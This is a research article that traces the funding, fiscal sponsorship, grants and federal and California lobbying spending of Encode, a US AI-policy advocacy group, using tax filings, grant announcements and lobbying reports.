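# Encode Justice's funding and spending: what tax filings and other public records show

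## Which organisations file tax returns for Encode's money

Encode is a US advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, while she was at high school in San Jose, California. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, it first worked on the use of AI in criminal justice and surveillance, and it had over 600 student members by October 2023. Its work has since moved to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. (In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or formally backs a legislator's bill.) Encode's website now lists three frontier AI laws among its wins: California's SB 53 (which it sponsored), New York's RAISE Act and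 Illinois's SB 315. The group had dropped "Justice" from its name by December 2024, and its legal entity today is Encode AI Corporation.

No annual tax return from Encode has been found under either of its names, Encode Justice or Encode AI Corporation. In its early years, the group was a project of other nonprofits, which received its money and reported it as part of their own. Those nonprofits' returns are public, but it is hard to tell from them how much Encode itself raised or spent.

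### What a Form 990 contains and when it appears

Most US organisations exempt from federal tax must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The full form covers revenue and spending by type, assets and debts, officers' pay and the largest programmes, and it lists grants above $5,000 to other US organisations. The public copy normally leaves out donors' names.

According to ProPublica's *March On* page, an organisation with under $200,000 in revenue and under $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, the 990-EZ. One that takes in less than $50,000 need only send the 990-N, an electronic postcard confirming that it still exists. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, the free database where most people read these returns, doesn't include the postcards, so a very small group can comply with the law and have no entry there.

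A return is due on the fifteenth day of the fifth month after the organisation's financial year ends, which is 15 May for a calendar-year filer. Any organisation that asks gets an automatic six-month extension, which moves that date to mid-November. ProPublica can add the return to its database only after the IRS has processed and released it. So a gift received in January 2025 may first appear on a return filed in November 2026, and in the database some time after that.

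### How a sponsored project drops out of sight

A fiscal sponsor is a tax-exempt organisation that receives and spends money for a project that lacks tax-exempt status. One such sponsor, BFI, describes itself on its *Fiscal Sponsorship* page as a "conduit for financial resources" that also handles the administration.

A donor gives money to the sponsor and earmarks it for the project. The sponsor records the gift as its own revenue, keeps a fee, and holds the rest to spend for the project. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *March On Foundation* entry lists that charity's fee as 8%, or $4,000 on a gift of $50,000. Each year, the sponsor files one tax return that combines its own income and spending with those of all its projects.

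The agreement between sponsor and project determines how much an outsider can learn from that return. Under what sponsors call Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. Its organisers are the sponsor's employees, and their pay is combined with other staff pay in the sponsor's salary line. Under Model C, the project is a separate body and the sponsor passes money to it as a grant, so its name should appear in the grants schedule once the year's total exceeds $5,000. Mediators Foundation offers both models on its *Project Cultivation* page and recommends a hybrid of Model C for most projects, because the hybrid lets them run their own work. Public records don't show which model Encode had.

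### The four organisations

Two of the names are easy to confuse. March On Foundation has been a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code since 2017, so donors can deduct their gifts and the law limits its lobbying. Charity Navigator's *March on Foundation* profile lists it as a fiscal sponsor and gives its Employer Identification Number (EIN), the number under which the IRS keeps an organisation's returns, as 82-0958114.

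March On is a separate organisation from March On Foundation, with the EIN 82-3045346. It is a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation. Donors cannot deduct gifts to it as charity, and it may lobby without a fixed limit. Its youth wing is Future Coalition. March On's 2019 and 2020 returns list Katie Eder on its payroll as Future Coalition's executive director.

Future Incubator connects Encode to both March On and Future Coalition. In October 2023, InfluenceWatch described Encode Justice as a fiscal project of Future Incubator, which it called a joint programme of the two. Its source for the link is Encode Justice's donation page on the fundraising platform ActBlue. The page still lists Future Incubator as the fundraiser, though it no longer accepts gifts. The two sources therefore amount to one piece of evidence, but it is good evidence because it concerns the account that received the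 donations.

At that time Future Incubator was a programme, not yet a separate charity. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory dates its 501(c)(3) status and first sponsorship to 2025, so another organisation had to hold the money before then. Future Incubator's own donation page routes gifts through ActBlue Civics, the arm of the platform that serves 501(c)(4) groups, which suggests that March On held it. But March On Foundation claimed the same programme in its 2023 return, calling it "our fiscal sponsorship program with Future Coalition". Both organisations were evidently involved, and they also shared staff. Esther Pang was March On's programme director in 2022, became executive director of March On Foundation, and now runs Future Incubator as well.

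The fourth organisation is Encode AI Corporation. Congress.wiki, a third-party site that summarises lobbying filings, describes it as a 501(c)(4), but no known IRS document confirms this.

| Organisation | Tax status | EIN | Link to Encode | Returns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March On Foundation | 501(c)(3) since 2017 | 82-0958114 | Received a 2024 grant for Encode Justice | 2023, with some figures for 2019–2022 |
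| March On, with Future Coalition | 501(c)(4) | 82-3045346 | Helped run the programme that sponsored Encode Justice | 2018–2022 |
| Future Incubator | Programme; 501(c)(3) since 2025 | Not found | Encode Justice's sponsor in October 2023 | None |
| Encode AI Corporation | 501(c)(4), on one secondary source | Not found | Encode's own legal entity | None |

### Why the sponsors' totals are not Encode's budget

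March On took in $7,460,540 in 2022 and spent $7,313,606. March On Foundation had revenue of $3,472,105 and expenses of $4,687,567 in 2023, according to the return data that Siviq republishes. These figures are a poor measure of Encode's size. In an October 2025 headline, Fortune (2025) called Encode a three-person nonprofit, and Encode's website now lists ten people. March On spent about $3.1 million on salaries in 2022, including those of executives.

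The foundation reported that its programme with Future Coalition had grown to 27 projects. Dividing its 2023 spending evenly would give each project about $174,000, but nothing suggests an even split. Encode, a national network of student volunteers in its third year, could have spent much more or less than that.

Adding the two organisations' figures together overstates both revenue and spending, because much of the money passed through both organisations and is counted twice. In 2023 March On Foundation made one grant of $4,374,023, or 93% of its total spending, to March On, at an address in Denver. The stated purpose was support for various youth-led and grassroots organisations.

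| Year | March On: revenue | March On: expenses | March On Foundation: contributions received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,141,378 | $966,633 | – |
| 2019 | $1,298,059 | $1,194,576 | $1,008,527 |
| 2020 | $4,330,929 | $4,189,749 | $2,891,596 |
| 2021 | $8,105,269 | $7,526,753 | $6,782,555 |
| 2022 | $7,460,540 | $7,313,606 | $5,973,783 |
| 2023 | No return found | No return found | $3,816,409 |

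The same double counting probably affects earlier years. March On Foundation paid out $5,651,060 in grants in 2022. If most of that also went to March On, it made up around three quarters of March On's revenue that year. We don't know when Encode joined the programme, and the earliest dated evidence of it there is from October 2023. The growth from 2019 to 2021 therefore may not be due to Encode, even though Encode started in 2020.

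The foundation received $3,816,409 in contributions in 2023 but lost $344,336 on sales of securities, so its total revenue was lower than its contributions. In 2022 it lost over $2.1 million on such sales. These losses do not affect any single project's income.

### Whether a sponsor's return names Encode

March On Foundation described its sponsored projects in 2023 only by number and theme, and the grants schedule in its tax return lists a single recipient, March On. Apart from that grant, the foundation's programme spending for all projects came to $75,060. Of this, $1,120 went to other organisations, $4,347 to individuals, and the rest to fees, office costs and similar items. If more than a few tens of thousands of dollars of Encode's money passed through the foundation in 2023, most of it very likely went on to March On.

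The relevant return would then be March On's for 2023, but ProPublica doesn't have it. The latest one there covers 2022, and March On no longer appears on the IRS's list of exempt organisations. A group can leave that list because it closed, merged or lost its exemption, and ProPublica gives no reason. March On received a $4.4 million grant in 2023, so it was far too large to file the IRS's short "postcard" for small organisations and had to file a full return.

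The figures ProPublica extracts from March On's returns for 2018 to 2022 cover totals and officers' pay, and neither Encode nor Revanur appears in them. A sponsored project is more likely to appear in a full filing's programme descriptions or grants schedule. A mention there would prove the relationship for that year, but it would include an amount only if March On had made a grant to Encode as a separate body or had reported the project as a programme with its own expenses.

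### When Encode left its sponsors

The *2025 Incubation Report* from New Venture Fund, a large fiscal sponsor, gives the usual reasons projects leave their sponsors. Some plan from the start to become independent, and others grow until a new entity makes sense. Encode seems to have made this change between a grant in 2024 and the first weeks of 2025.

The best evidence comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its 2024 round, "Encode Justice" applied and March On Foundation received the money. In the 2025 round, Encode AI Corporation both applied and received the money. The "Receiving Charity" column in the fund's table also includes ordinary companies, so Encode's listing there does not show that it is a charity.

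Between those rounds, Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, was stamped by the court on 27 December 2024. Its signature block has only the name "Encode", as does the press release that Encode (2024) issued two days later. The new name is weak evidence of a new legal entity, since a sponsored project can also rename itself. Encode AI Corporation's federal lobbying registration, also from between the rounds, is stronger evidence. It took effect on 1 March 2025, so the corporation existed by then.

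The corporation was formed no later than that date, but the last of Encode's money may have left its sponsors on a different date. A sponsor may hold a balance for months after a project leaves. Payment details can also change after a funder announces a grant. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says the fund may revise them as applicants send updates about their fiscal sponsors. The corporation's founding papers and any transfer agreement with March On Foundation would establish both dates.

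A 501(c)(4) can also have a linked charity. Many advocacy groups keep a 501(c)(3) partner or a sponsored fund because private foundations can give to charities more easily. Encode credits several foundations on its website but doesn't name a charity through which they give. No linked charity has been found, though one could exist under a sponsor's name and EIN, as Encode Justice once did.

### Whether Encode has a return of its own

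No tax return from Encode AI Corporation has surfaced for any year. Its EIN appears in neither its lobbying registration nor the grant tables, so we can search only by name. A 501(c)(4) can operate after notifying the IRS that it exists, without applying for recognition, so the corporation's absence from a list of recognised organisations proves little.

If its founders set up the corporation in 2024 and it uses calendar years, its first return was due in May 2025, or in November 2025 with an extension. That first period could have lasted only weeks, and if receipts were under $50,000, the corporation could have filed just an e-Postcard, which Nonprofit Explorer would not show. If they set it up in early 2025, the first return covers that year and was due on 15 May 2026, or on 16 November 2026 with an extension.

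In either case, the 2025 return should be the first substantial one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for the corporation in its 2025 round, and receiving that sum within the year would by itself require the full Form 990. If the corporation files on a calendar-year basis and used the whole extension, it would have filed the return only weeks ago, so 2027 is a reasonable guess for when it will appear in Nonprofit Explorer. The wait could be longer if its financial year ends in June.

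It would be quicker to ask Encode AI Corporation for its first Form 990, which would show its EIN, revenue, spending and officers' pay. Tax-exempt organisations must give a copy of their three most recent annual returns to anyone who asks, unless they already publish them online.

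## Grants to Encode and the growth of its funding

Encode AI Corporation's first Form 990 should show how much money the group raised, but probably not who gave it. Anyone looking for the donors has to start with the funders' own records, which show at least $916,000 in grants reported or recommended for Encode between 2023 and 2025, most of it from two funders.

### Why a recipient's return leaves out its donors

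Exempt organisations report their larger contributors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in a year, on Schedule B of Form 990. A charity must give the IRS each contributor's name but can remove the names from the copy it shows the public. A rule the US Treasury issued in May 2020 lets most other exempt organisations, including 501(c)(4)s, leave contributors' names and addresses off the IRS's copy too. Encode AI Corporation appears to be a 501(c)(4). These organisations must still report the amounts and keep the names in their own files.

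The rest of the form combines gifts into totals. For example, the first page of Partnership on AI's *2024 990 form* (2026) reports everything the AI policy nonprofit received from donors on a single line, "Contributions and grants", which doesn't show how many donors there were.

Funders' tax returns are more useful because they list individual grants. A private foundation reports the recipient, amount and purpose of every grant on its Form 990-PF. Other tax-exempt funders list their larger US grants on the ordinary Form 990. Individuals publish nothing about their gifts, and neither do the limited liability companies (LLCs) through which some wealthy donors give. Some funders also announce grants on their websites, but the announced sum is usually a recommendation, and the actual payment may differ.

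### Heising-Simons and the 2023 youth fund

The earliest grant with a known amount dates from 2023, when the Heising-Simons Action Fund gave $100,000 to March On. Grantable, a company that compiles grant data from tax returns, gives the purpose as "for the Encode Justice project". Grantable's page on March On lists 29 grants for 2020 to 2025, and this is the only one whose stated purpose names Encode. It is the clearest record of any grant to Encode, because a single entry gives the amount, year, legal recipient and project.

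On its website, Encode credits the Heising-Simons Foundation, which is separate from the action fund. Encode may have used the foundation's name because it is better known. Any grant from the foundation itself should appear on its 990-PF.

In August 2023 the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, a pooled fund backed by several philanthropies, chose Encode Justice as one of its first grantees. According to Hopelab's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million to Create Safe and Inclusive* (2023), a press release from one of the backers, 26 organisations shared $2 million. The fund didn't publish individual amounts. An equal split would have been about $77,000 each, but grantees ranged from a student's documentary to established groups such as Public Knowledge, so Encode's share could have been well above or below that.

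Future Incubator, Encode's sponsor at the time, was also one of the 26. A payment from the youth fund to March On or March On Foundation could therefore have been for the sponsor's own work, for Encode, or for both.

If Encode's share went to March On Foundation first, the foundation probably passed it on as part of its large yearly grant to March On, and no public record lists it separately. Grantable lists that grant under the name "March on Maryland".

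### Omidyar Network

No record has turned up of a direct grant to Encode from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, although some accounts describe it as Encode's main early funder. Some of its money probably reached Encode through the youth fund, which Emma Leiken, who worked on Omidyar Network's responsible technology team, co-founded. Omidyar Network was one of 14 organisations that put money into the fund. Grantable's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc* (2026) lists the fund's $2 million among Omidyar Network's own recent activities, which could lead readers to credit it with the whole amount.

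A direct grant could have come from either of two sources. One is Omidyar Network Fund (EIN 20-1173866), a private foundation that files a 990-PF. It made 242 grants in 2024, worth $38.1 million in total. Grantable's profile shows the ten largest and a handful from the start of the alphabet, and none went to Encode or March On. The tenth largest was $250,000, so any grant to either group that year was no bigger than that.

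Omidyar's returns for 2021 to 2023 matter more because those were Encode's early years. Grantable lists no payment from Omidyar to March On in that period, but a private foundation would more likely have given to the charity, March On Foundation, so the charity's EIN is the one to search for in Omidyar's returns.

Omidyar also makes grants through an LLC, which can give to 501(c)(4) groups and other organisations that aren't charities. The LLC doesn't file a public list of its grants, so even a complete search of the 990-PFs could miss an Omidyar grant to Encode.

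### Survival and Flourishing Fund

The largest known sum comes from Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation process. Evaluators read the applications, and each estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software turns their estimates into recommended amounts. The evaluators work in a main track and two smaller ones, called Freedom and Fairness. The resulting grants may be much smaller than an applicant's budget.

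Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a total of $50,000 for Encode Justice. The Freedom track recommended $21,000, and the other $29,000 came from a calculation that averages all the evaluators' estimates. March On Foundation's usual 8% fee would have left Encode $46,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 a year later, $504,000 of it through the Freedom track and $12,000 through the main track. The Freedom track's three evaluators were Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one who chose to stay anonymous. Nearly all of Encode's largest known grant therefore depended on the judgement of three people, and a different panel could have recommended far less.

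Both totals include money that the fund had already promised Encode through "speculation grants", which it makes before a round is over. These were $10,000 in 2024 and $234,000 in 2025, leaving $282,000 of the 2025 total still to come. The fund reports separately any amount by which speculation grants exceed the recommended total.

Encode had probably received most of the $234,000 by the time of the announcement. Across the whole round, only about $50,000 in speculation grants was still unpaid, apart from those tied to matching donations, and Encode's grant had no matching condition. The remaining $282,000 is less certain. The fund warns that Tallinn may not complete some grants if they are too difficult or slow to arrange. If he pays as an individual, there will be no funder's tax return to check.

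The Survival and Flourishing Fund also suggested that other donors give more. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates how the fund's evaluators would have divided a larger budget. Encode AI Corporation would have received $50,000 more if the budget had grown by $5 million, or $170,000 more if it had grown by $15 million. Neither amount is a grant, and there is no sign that another donor took up the suggestion.

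The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations throughout the autumn and expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. No award to Encode from that round has been found.

### Future of Life Institute: $250,000 or $25,000?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies and funds other groups. Its records on Encode seem to conflict. It announced a $250,000 grant on its website, but one entry on its tax return suggests it paid only $25,000.

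The larger figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), a page posted on 1 February 2025, which lists $250,000 as the "amount recommended" for general support. The institute's *2024 Grants* also lists the grant, with the status "Funds allocated", so the institute treats it as a 2024 award even though it announced the amount in 2025.

The smaller figure comes from FLI's 2024 tax return, as Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* presents it. FLI paid $25,000 to Future Coalition in Denver, March On's youth wing, for "advocacy for a future with human-centered artificial intelligence". The entry doesn't name Encode, but the money was very likely for Encode because FLI's website describes the group in very similar words.

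A second entry on the same return does name Encode. FLI gave $2,470,096 to Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that holds money for donors and makes grants on their advice. The stated purpose was to support "sponsored projects" including Encode, Tarbell (a journalism organisation) and The Elders (a group of former world leaders). The money was also for the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war. FLI didn't say how much was for each. Encode, Tarbell and The Elders also have grants on FLI's 2024 page, so FLI probably paid those grants through the community foundation.

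The $250,000 doesn't seem to be anywhere else on the return. Grantable counts 12 grants in 2024, totaling $6.3 million, and identifies 11 of them. The other is at most $15,000, because it isn't among the ten largest.

There are several ways to reconcile the figures:

- **One grant in two parts.** FLI could have sent $25,000 to March On for advocacy and $225,000 through the community foundation, which adds up to the announced $250,000. Charities often handle advocacy money separately because the law limits their lobbying.
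- **Two grants.** The whole $250,000 could have gone through the community foundation, with the $25,000 on top. The two groups worked together on a campaign against deepfakes that year, according to Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), so a small separate grant for advocacy is plausible.
- **Instalments.** The $25,000 could have been a first payment, with the rest due in 2025. This is less likely, since FLI had already sent other money for Encode to the community foundation in 2024.
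- **A mistake.** Someone could have dropped or added a zero. The community foundation entry gives a simpler explanation for the difference.

The first two explanations fit the records best, but there is no public evidence showing which is correct. If FLI's money reached Encode in full, the total was $250,000 or $275,000.

Silicon Valley Community Foundation's returns for 2024 and 2025 could help show whether there was one grant or two. A payment of $225,000 to March On Foundation or Encode AI Corporation would suggest one, and a payment of $250,000 would suggest two. However, the community foundation manages money for many donors, and its returns may combine several donors' gifts to the same recipient. FLI could settle the question more quickly by saying what it paid and to whom.

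Grantable's list may also be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* lists $7,262,618 in grants to charitable organisations, almost $1 million more than Grantable's total. Grants to foreign organisations could explain much of the gap, because FLI reports them on a different schedule of its tax return. But FLI's 2024 page also includes support for research by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Grantable shows no clear match. FLI may have paid some of its 2024 awards in another year or by another route.

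FLI appears to file as a public charity, although Grantable labels its return a 990-PF. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* has an ordinary Form 990 for every year from 2014 to 2024, and the figures it extracts are those of the ordinary form. If so, FLI's return won't list US grants of $5,000 or less.

No Future of Life Institute grant to Encode for 2025 has been found. The institute's *2025 grants* includes awards to an association for safe and ethical AI and to a European policy fellowship.

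### The other funders on Encode's list

On its website, Encode also credits the Archewell Foundation, the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance. No amounts for these three have been found. Archewell, which Prince Harry and Meghan Markle founded, was one of the youth fund's backers and sat on its advisory committee. Encode lists Archewell and the youth fund separately, but the two entries may refer to the same money.

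Encode introduces its list with "such as", so there may be other foundations. It says it has "a variety of individual donors" but doesn't name any. It doesn't accept money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. As worded, that policy would allow gifts from people who invest in AI companies or work at them below executive level.

### Known grants by year

| Year | Funder | Amount | Legal recipient | Type of record |
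|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Heising-Simons Action Fund | $100,000 | March On | Tax return data, from Grantable |
| 2023 | Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | Unknown share of $2 million | Not stated | Press release, from Hopelab |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | Probably Silicon Valley Community Foundation, at least in part | Recommended grant, from Future of Life Institute |
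| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $25,000, possibly part of the $250,000 | March On, as Future Coalition | Tax return data, from Grantable |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $50,000 | March On Foundation | Recommended grant, from Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $516,000 | Encode AI Corporation | Recommended grant, from Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2026 | None found | – | – | – |

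The known amounts total $100,000 in 2023, between $300,000 and $325,000 in 2024, and $516,000 in 2025. Whether funding grew steadily depends on when FLI's money arrived. If the part that went through the community foundation reached Encode only in early 2025, the 2024 total falls to $75,000 and the 2025 total rises to at least $741,000. The 2023 figure is too low because it leaves out the youth fund. An average share of that fund would bring it to about $177,000.

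Tallinn's two grants are better evidence of growth, since they came from the same funder through the same process a year apart. His recommended support for Encode rose tenfold. The whole round grew from $19.01 million to $34.33 million, and Encode's share of it rose from about 0.3% to 1.5%. Encode had become much more attractive to this funder, but its total income may not have grown tenfold.

Tallinn and FLI together account for almost 90% of the known money. They aren't entirely independent, because Tallinn has been on FLI's board since its founding, according to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. Their share of Encode's actual income could be much smaller, because both publish the amounts they recommend, while the known total leaves out individual donors and several of the foundations on Encode's list.

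These figures don't amount to a budget, because they leave out an unknown amount of income and include recommended sums that may have changed before payment. Encode could also have spread a grant over several years, so even a complete list of grants wouldn't show what it spent in any one year. Its website now lists ten people, which suggests that it has more money than the table shows. If all ten were paid full-time staff, $516,000 would cover less than $52,000 each, before rent, travel or other costs. Once Encode's 2025 tax return is public, the table can be compared with the revenue it reports.

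## What Encode spends on lobbying and campaigns

The only lobbying report found so far from Encode itself lists $50,000 of federal lobbying from April to June 2025. Because it covers only federal lobbying, it leaves out the campaigns on California bills that made the group known. No record found so far shows how much Encode spent on those campaigns.

### The campaign for SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess the risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage before using or releasing a model, and barred its use if the risk was unreasonable. The bill covered companies that spent $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one, as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

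The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis for legislators, lists two groups that co-sponsored the bill with Encode. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

In California, only a legislator can introduce a bill, but an outside group can sponsor it. The sponsor often supplies the idea or a first draft, then recruits supporters, finds witnesses for hearings and helps negotiate changes. It doesn't have to spend any particular sum or publish a budget for the campaign.

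Encode and its partners seem to have done a good deal of this work. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote that it owed "much of its specifics and support" to the three co-sponsors. How they divided the costs is unknown. Some of the people involved weren't on Encode's payroll at the time. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, spoke for the bill as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to KQED, so the Action Fund paid him.

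A Form 990 is unlikely to show what Encode spent on SB 1047, because an organisation can describe all its policy work on the form as one programme without naming a bill.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. March On Foundation was still receiving money for Encode that year, so Encode's costs for the campaign are most likely in its fiscal sponsors' 2024 returns, mixed with the costs of the sponsors' other projects. This makes Encode's share even harder to identify.

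### California's lobbying records

The state's lobbying reports are a better place to look. Organisations that employ lobbyists file these reports every quarter, listing their lobbying payments and the bills involved, according to the California Secretary of State's *The Lobbying Directory 2023-2024* (2023). The reports don't give an amount for each bill, so a report would come close to showing what the SB 53 campaign cost that quarter if it listed only that bill, but not if it listed ten.

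Web searches turn up no such report from Encode for the 2023–24 or 2025–26 session. This is weak evidence that none exists, because search engines don't reliably cover filings in Cal-Access, the state's lobbying database. Reports for 2023–24 could also be listed under March On or March On Foundation, since a fiscal sponsor may have filed on Encode's behalf.

*Lobbyist Employers* (2023), a list from California's Fair Political Practices Commission for the 2023–24 session, also omits Encode. It includes two opponents of SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, but omits Encode's two co-sponsors of the bill, one of which is a lobbying organisation. Because of these omissions, and because the list may predate the bill, it is weak evidence about who paid to support it.

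Encode could also have lobbied legally without registering. The FPPC's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) exempts "$5,000 filers" from registration. These are groups that have no lobbyist but spend at least $5,000 in a quarter trying to influence state decisions. They still have to report what they spend. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only after spending a third of a month's paid time in direct contact with officials. Staff who mainly write briefings or organise supporters may never reach that level, and unpaid student volunteers don't count.

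Encode's spending on SB 53 should have been easier to trace, because by 2025 the group had its own legal entity. The bill requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote, lists Encode as a "source" of the bill, the legislature's term for a sponsor. The other two sources were Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047.

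The campaign for SB 53 may have been cheaper. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", and the Senate first passed it 37–0. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Such negotiations take staff time but little advertising.

Encode had some outside help with publicity. The press contact on its July 2025 release about SB 53 has an email address at Glen Echo Group, a Washington communications firm. The firm's fee, if it charged one, is unknown. Press work like this doesn't normally count as lobbying under federal law, so a fee for it probably wouldn't appear in Encode's federal lobbying reports.

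### New York and Illinois

How much Encode spent in New York and Illinois is unclear. Encode says it "helped pass" New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a weaker claim than its statement that it "formally sponsored" California's SB 53. None of the ten people on its website is based in New York or Illinois. Both facts suggest a smaller campaign than in California, although Encode could have hired local lobbyists or relied on partner groups.

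New York's lobbying register is more likely to contain a useful figure. Groups that spend more than $5,000 a year on lobbying there must report it, including what they pay outside lobbyists. Illinois also requires lobbyists to register, but its reports mostly cover spending on officials, such as meals and gifts, and generally leave out the lobbyist's own fee.

### How much a nonprofit may lobby

The law limits a charity's lobbying in one of two ways, neither of which applies to Encode AI Corporation if it is a 501(c)(4).

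By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The law gives no percentage, so the IRS judges each case on its facts. A charity that wants more certainty can choose the sliding scale in section 501(h) of the tax code, which bases the limit on what the charity spends on its exempt purposes:

| Yearly spending on exempt purposes | Share that may go to lobbying |
|---|---|
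| First $500,000 | 20% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% |
| Anything above $1.5 million | 5%, up to a total limit of $1 million |

A charity that spends $800,000 may use up to $145,000 of it for lobbying, which is 20% of the first $500,000 plus 15% of the remaining $300,000. No more than a quarter of that limit, or $36,250, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it goes far over for several years.

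If Encode spent $50,000 a quarter on federal lobbying, it would spend $200,000 a year. Under the sliding scale, a charity with a budget of $800,000 couldn't spend that much on lobbying, even if it did no state lobbying. This is a good reason for a group like Encode to become a 501(c)(4), even though donors lose their tax deduction.

While Encode was under fiscal sponsorship, any lobbying March On Foundation paid for counted towards a limit that all the charity's projects shared. If the foundation had chosen the sliding scale, it could have spent at most about $384,000 on lobbying for its 27 projects, based on its 2023 expenses. March On, as a 501(c)(4), had no such limit. But if a charity gives money to a group like March On without restricting it to uses other than lobbying, some or all of the grant can count towards the charity's own limit.

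Charities report their lobbying on Schedule C of Form 990. Those on the sliding scale report their total lobbying spending, their grassroots lobbying spending and the limits on each. The others report an amount for each type of activity, such as mailings, rallies and meetings with legislators.

For 501(c)(4)s, the lobbying part of Schedule C is mainly about membership dues, because members can't deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying. A group that collects no dues can skip that part. Encode says donors and foundations support it and doesn't mention dues, so its first Form 990 may contain no lobbying total, even if lobbying is most of what it does.

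### Federal lobbying

Encode was working on federal law before its lobbying registration took effect in March 2025. It says it was responsible for a provision on AI and nuclear weapons in the defence bill that Congress passed in December 2024. No lobbying report for that work has been found. Encode may have spent too little to have to register, or March On may have reported the lobbying under its own name.

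For April to June 2025, Encode (2025) reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses. Its two lobbyists were Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, now its co-executive directors. They worked on three subjects:

- **The defence bill for 2026.** Encode lobbied on a programme to make AI more reliable at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also wanted some defence purchases to come with rules to reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction.
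- **State AI laws.** Republicans' main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained provisions to block states from regulating AI. Encode opposed them.
- **The TAKE IT DOWN Act.** This law makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. President Trump signed it in May 2025.

The report gives one total for all three. Filers round to the nearest $10,000, so the true sum was probably between $45,000 and $55,000. Encode calculated the total by "Method A", which uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act and covers only federal lobbying, so it would not include work on SB 53 in the same months.

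Encode later hired two outside firms. TheGroup DC, a Washington lobbying firm, registered to represent it from 1 September 2025. Congress.wiki gives a total of $90,000 for three of the firm's reports, which appear to run from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The amounts may be uneven because the first report covers only one month of work. The total still needs checking against the reports.

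The second firm, HillNorth, has filed a registration and one first-quarter report, probably for 2026. Congress.wiki lists no spending for that report. Firms don't have to give an exact figure for income below $5,000, so HillNorth may still have received a small fee.

| Quarter | Encode's own report | TheGroup DC | HillNorth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Not found | – | – |
| April–June 2025 | $50,000 | – | – |
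| July–September 2025 | Not found | Part of $90,000 | – |
| October–December 2025 | Not found | Part of $90,000 | – |
| January–March 2026 | Not found | Part of $90,000 | No spending shown |
| April–June 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| July–September 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Encode may still have lobbied in the blank quarters. A registered organisation must file a report every quarter until it ends its registration, and the deadline for July to September 2026 was 20 October. The missing reports should be in the federal lobbying database under Encode AI Corporation, unless Encode ended its registration or failed to file.

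Adding Encode's lobbying figures, once they are found, to those of its lobbying firms would count the firms' fees twice. The standard federal form, *Lobbying Report* (2026), has one line for income and another for expenses, and each filer completes only one. A firm reports its client's payments as income. An organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses, which should include any fees it paid to firms. Suppose Encode spent $50,000 on its own staff's lobbying in a quarter and paid TheGroup DC $30,000. Encode should report $80,000 and the firm $30,000. Adding the two would give $110,000, which is $30,000 more than Encode spent.

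Some tracking sites avoid double counting by using only the larger figure. LegiList's *HII*, a page about a shipbuilder, does this for each year. For Encode, this would leave out spending, because the two known figures cover different periods. TheGroup DC started work two months after Encode's reporting period ended, so its $90,000 can't be part of the $50,000 Encode reported.

Adding them is safe in this case, and they total about $140,000 between April 2025 and March 2026. If Congress.wiki's figure is right, Encode spent at least roughly that much on federal lobbying in those 12 months. The full amount was probably higher, since the sum includes nothing for Encode's own staff after June 2025.

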